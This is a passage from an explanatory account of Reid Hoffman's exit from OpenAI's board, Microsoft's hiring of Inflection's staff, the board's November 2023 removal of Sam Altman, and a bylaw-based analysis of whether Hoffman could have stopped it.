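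OpenAI Nonprofit was an odd case for either view. As a charity, it had no reason to mind if somebody else built a good chatbot, and it could have welcomed a director who knew what other labs were doing. But its board also governed a company with valuable secrets and investors who expected it to protect them. Keeping a co-founder of Inflection on the board would have become harder to defend as the two companies' products converged. Elson and Minow seem right about this case. Losing Hoffman's experience was a reason to replace him quickly with someone equally capable, which OpenAI failed to do before November.

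### Microsoft hires Inflection's staff

Inflection did not last long as a serious competitor. On 19 March 2024, nine months after the funding round, Microsoft announced it had hired Suleyman to lead a new division, Microsoft AI. Nearly all of Inflection's 70 or so employees went with him. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection $650 million. *The $650 Million Conflict* divides this into about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

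Microsoft did not buy the company itself. The Next Web's *Reid Hoffman leaves Microsoft's board to go 'founder mode'* (2026) called the deal an "acqui-hire", a purchase made mainly to get the staff. Hoffman was a director of Microsoft and also a co-founder of Inflection and an investor in it. Meyer had raised almost exactly this possibility in an article three months earlier. Chia warned that when a large company buys a smaller rival that one of its directors is involved in, shareholders who dislike the deal may sue and argue that the director was serving his own interests.

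The outcome partly supports Semafor's argument. Inflection raised more than a billion dollars but did not become much of a threat to ChatGPT, so any harm Hoffman could have done to OpenAI by helping it was probably small. But a board has to judge a conflict by what might happen, and nobody could have known the outcome in February 2023, when investors were about to bet heavily on Inflection's success.

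The deal would also have made his position at OpenAI much worse if he had stayed. Microsoft's Copilot products ran on OpenAI's models, and Inflection gave Microsoft a team and models that could make it less dependent on OpenAI. Hoffman would have been a director of both OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, while Microsoft paid a company he had co-founded for the means to compete with OpenAI.

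## The removal of Altman in November 2023 and Hoffman's support for him

OpenAI Nonprofit began 2023 with nine directors and had six by June. OpenAI's tax return for that year lists the departing directors' last days as 6 February for Hoffman, 25 February for Zilis and 31 May for Hurd. Nobody replaced them before the crisis in November. Of the remaining six, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were OpenAI executives. The other three were D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank on technology and security.

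Altman had been trying to add directors in the months before his removal, according to Semafor. He and some of the other directors disagreed about whom to choose, according to *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 25 people and reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. If electing a director took a majority, as it did under OpenAI's original bylaws, either the three executives or the three outsiders could block any candidate. Both sides had good reason to hold out, because three new directors could have decided any close vote.

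### Five days in November

On 16 November 2023 Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted during a 15-minute video call to dismiss Altman. They told him around noon the next day and announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, without giving details. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit as OpenAI's president within hours. On 19 November, after talks about Altman's return failed, the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Just before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, posted that he was hiring Altman and Brockman. By the next morning more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November. Altman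 returned as chief executive but not as a director, and D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, replaced Toner, McCauley and Sutskever.

### Could Hoffman have stopped it?

Semafor suggested on 19 November that if Hoffman had still been a director, he might have had "enough stature to possibly stop" the removal. His vote alone probably would not have stopped it.

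OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the bylaws that took effect in January 2016. Under these bylaws, each director has one vote. A majority of the directors in office must be present for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides. The table assumes that the same four directors would have voted against Altman whoever else was on the board, and that every additional director would have attended and supported him.

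| Former directors still on the board | Size of board | Votes needed | Result with four votes for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 6 | 4 | Removed |
| Hoffman | 7 | 4 | Removed |
| Hoffman and either Zilis or Hurd | 8 | 5 | Stays |
| Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd | 9 | 5 | Stays |

The four directors who voted against Altman had just enough votes for a majority on a board of six, and would have had just enough on a board of seven. Hoffman's presence would therefore have mattered only if he had persuaded one of the four to change their mind, or if at least one of the other two departed directors had also stayed and voted with him. The second condition is uncertain too. Zilis later sued OpenAI alongside Musk, and if she had joined the four against Altman, they would have had five votes out of nine.

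These may not be the rules that applied in 2023. The 2016 bylaws limited the board to seven people, and OpenAI had eight directors by 2019, so it presumably amended them. There is no sign that it adopted a two-thirds rule, under which Hoffman's vote would have saved Altman, though the four of six directors who removed Altman would have met that threshold exactly. OpenAI's 2023 tax return describes the same basic arrangement as the 2016 bylaws, in which the directors are also the charity's "members" and elect the board in that capacity.

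That double role could have made a secret removal easier. A majority of the members could remove a director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. Dismissing the chief executive was up to the board, which needed either a meeting or the written consent of every director. A meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director if the notice went out by phone or email. The four could have first removed Altman and Brockman as directors and then, as the only directors left, dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. It is unclear whether they did this. If Hoffman had been on the board, they would have needed his signature or a meeting that he knew about two days ahead, unless they had removed Hoffman too. He might therefore have been able to delay the dismissal and warn Altman, even without the votes to defeat it.

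### What Sutskever was waiting for

In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified about the timing of the removal. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he agreed that he had been waiting until the board's make-up would allow Altman's replacement. He wanted a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he said came about through "a sequence of rapid departures". He had been considering the removal for at least a year, beginning while Hoffman was still a director, but had not thought it feasible.

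Sutskever's answer is the best evidence that the departures made the removal possible. It is weaker evidence about Hoffman in particular because Sutskever could not remember who had left, although the three exits of 2023 fit his description and Hoffman was on good public terms with Altman. The answer also concerns whether Sutskever thought a removal could succeed, which may have mattered more than the exact count. If he had expected three or four directors to take Altman's side, he might have hesitated to approach the others.

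Secrecy would also have been harder with Hoffman on the board. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, using a form of disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Hoffman would have been another outside director, so the group would have had to either include him or hide the discussions from him.

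If the directors had let Hoffman in, he would have had a reasonable chance of changing the outcome. He needed to persuade only one of them, and Sutskever changed sides within four days of the vote. The case against Altman also had weaknesses that an experienced director might have noticed. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked several of her accounts with the people involved. He said it hadn't occurred to him to do so. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

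Those criticisms deserve some caution because OpenAI's lawyer drew them out, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. The three outside directors also held out for days against OpenAI's staff, Microsoft and much of Silicon Valley, so one more colleague arguing for Altman might not have swayed them. It seems more likely that Hoffman would have delayed the removal, perhaps by insisting on interviews or an outside investigation first, than that he would have prevented it. The board might still have fired Altman a few weeks later and explained its decision better.

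### What Hoffman said about it

Hoffman's known public support for Altman came after the five-day crisis. On 19 November his spokeswoman declined to comment to Semafor. Neither Semafor's article nor the Times reconstruction includes a public statement by him from those five days. The reconstruction describes people helping Altman, including Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and the investor Ron Conway, but does not mention Hoffman.

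Hoffman said he had communicated with Altman but had not spoken with any of the board members, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2023). The report gives no date for the communication, so it may have taken place during the crisis or after it. Hoffman was also a Microsoft director when Nadella offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. He may have discussed the offer with Nadella, but neither of the two accounts of the crisis mentions such a discussion.

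Hoffman spoke about the removal at a WIRED conference in San Francisco on 5 December, two weeks after the deal to reinstate Altman. He said the board's announcement had left him wondering what was going on, and added, "I still don't think we fully know." He thought the world was "in a much better place" with Altman back in charge, and called him "very competent". He also praised Nadella, who he thought would have hired everybody from OpenAI if there had been no other option.

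WIRED's headline fairly called this a "vote of confidence" in Altman, but Hoffman endorsed Altman's ability to run the company while saying he did not know why the board had dismissed him. He had heard from only one side, and his remarks did not answer the general accusation against Altman, which he could have known. The International Business Times' *Former OpenAI Director Says He Is Still Unsure* reports that a memo to OpenAI's staff had blamed the dismissal on Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency with the board.

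Hoffman returned to the subject on 9 January 2024, in a podcast conversation with the writer Robert Wright. The episode guide for *Techno-Optimism vs. Techno-Pessimism* (Wright, 2024) lists about fourteen minutes on Altman and "the OpenAI drama", described as "a (semi-) behind-the-scenes view". This suggests that Hoffman had some inside knowledge by then, though podcast descriptions tend to be exaggerated.

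Hoffman's ties to Microsoft, his foundation's stake and the startups he backed gave him reasons to want a stable OpenAI, though Inflection might have gained from OpenAI's collapse. He praised Altman even though Altman had reportedly pushed him off the board earlier that year. None of this makes his praise insincere. One would expect an investor who had known Altman for years and thought him good at the job to support him, but that support is not independent evidence about whether the board was right.

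### Hoffman's view of AI risk

Hoffman was much more optimistic about AI than the directors who removed Altman. According to the Times reconstruction, the three outside directors were united by concern that AI could become more intelligent than humans, and Sutskever was afraid that it could wipe out humanity. *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to 'fumble the future'* (Sternlicht, 2023) reported on 12 December 2023, a week after the WIRED event, that Hoffman regarded AI's risks as speed bumps on the way to transformative innovation.

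He opposes a pause in AI development partly because of that optimism and partly because he thinks a pause is impractical. In an interview with Fortune (2025), he argued that people can decide whether to adopt a product, but that they have no simple way to decide together whether to build it. Unless large numbers of people across several industries and governments refuse, he said, "this stuff is going to end up being built". He thinks it will be built in good ways, and that people can steer it towards better ones.

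The practical half of the argument is fairly strong. A single company that stops may just fall behind a less careful one, and agreement between governments is hard to get. But the appeal to consumer choice works best for risks that fall on a product's users, and people who never use a chatbot cannot opt out of the kind of disaster that Sutskever feared. The difficulty of reaching an agreement is also a reason to try to make it easier, and does not show that a pause would be undesirable if enough governments agreed to it.

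Semafor's reporter thought Hoffman's optimism would have been a useful counterweight on the board. That may be true, but his optimism would have helped Altman only if the dispute was mainly about safety, and the former directors have said it was mainly about honesty.

### The directors' case against Altman

Toner publicly set out the case for Altman's removal in May 2024. She said he had kept information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She and McCauley had just argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024).

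Both women testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quoted Toner's video testimony that there was "no one single cause" for the removal. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight, and said the process began when Sutskever came to her with concerns. On 11 May 2026 Sutskever confirmed that his memo had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he later signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company, which is different from saying he had been wrong about Altman. Altman testified the next day that he disagreed with this description and considered himself honest and trustworthy.

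In October 2023 Toner published a paper that praised Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, for delaying a product, and contrasted this with the rush that followed ChatGPT. Altman thought the paper had harmed OpenAI. According to people who spoke to the Times, he then told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley called the claim about her "absolutely false", and an OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman remembered the conversations very differently. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled discussing Toner's possible departure with Altman and at one point supporting it, but his testimony does not settle what Altman said about McCauley.

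The evidence for the directors' case is uneven. Much of Sutskever's memo was second-hand, and he testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But some of it came from his own experience. He said Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The three outside directors could also draw on their own dealings with Altman. Several people who worked closely with him reached similar conclusions, which supports the case somewhat, even though they had talked to each other and were defending a decision that had gone badly for them.

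Taylor and Summers, the two new directors, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board the same month. The finding means that the directors did not have to dismiss him, but it does not settle whether they were entitled to or whether he had been candid with them. OpenAI did not publish a full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the complaints. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, saw no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but said he was too removed from the process to judge the investigation.

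Hoffman's praise and the directors' complaint can both be right, because Altman could be an excellent chief executive by Silicon Valley's standards and still withhold information from those who were supposed to supervise him. Investors in an ordinary startup might accept that. It was a more serious problem at OpenAI, where the charity's board was meant to have the power to overrule the company and relied heavily on its chief executive for information.

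### An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic

By June 2026 Hoffman had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX 'isn't an AI company'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which does not give the size of either stake. Sutskever testified that during the November 2023 crisis the directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that he was very unhappy about it. The talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

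Hoffman said OpenAI and Anthropic could both succeed, with "a lot of room for both of them to win incredibly". He described Anthropic as strong in coding and expanding into design and law, and ChatGPT as closer to a search engine for consumers. If AI becomes as widespread as electricity, he expects both companies to be among its main providers. He also criticised the US government for ordering Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models that month, calling the approach "autocratic willy-nilly" and objecting that OpenAI had faced nothing similar. Lichtenberg pointed out that Hoffman has a financial interest in these arguments.

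The interview took place about six weeks after Toner, McCauley and Sutskever testified. In Lichtenberg's account, Hoffman talked about OpenAI's products and prospects but not about Altman's candour or how the company is governed. He said he had helped build trust between Microsoft and OpenAI early in their partnership.
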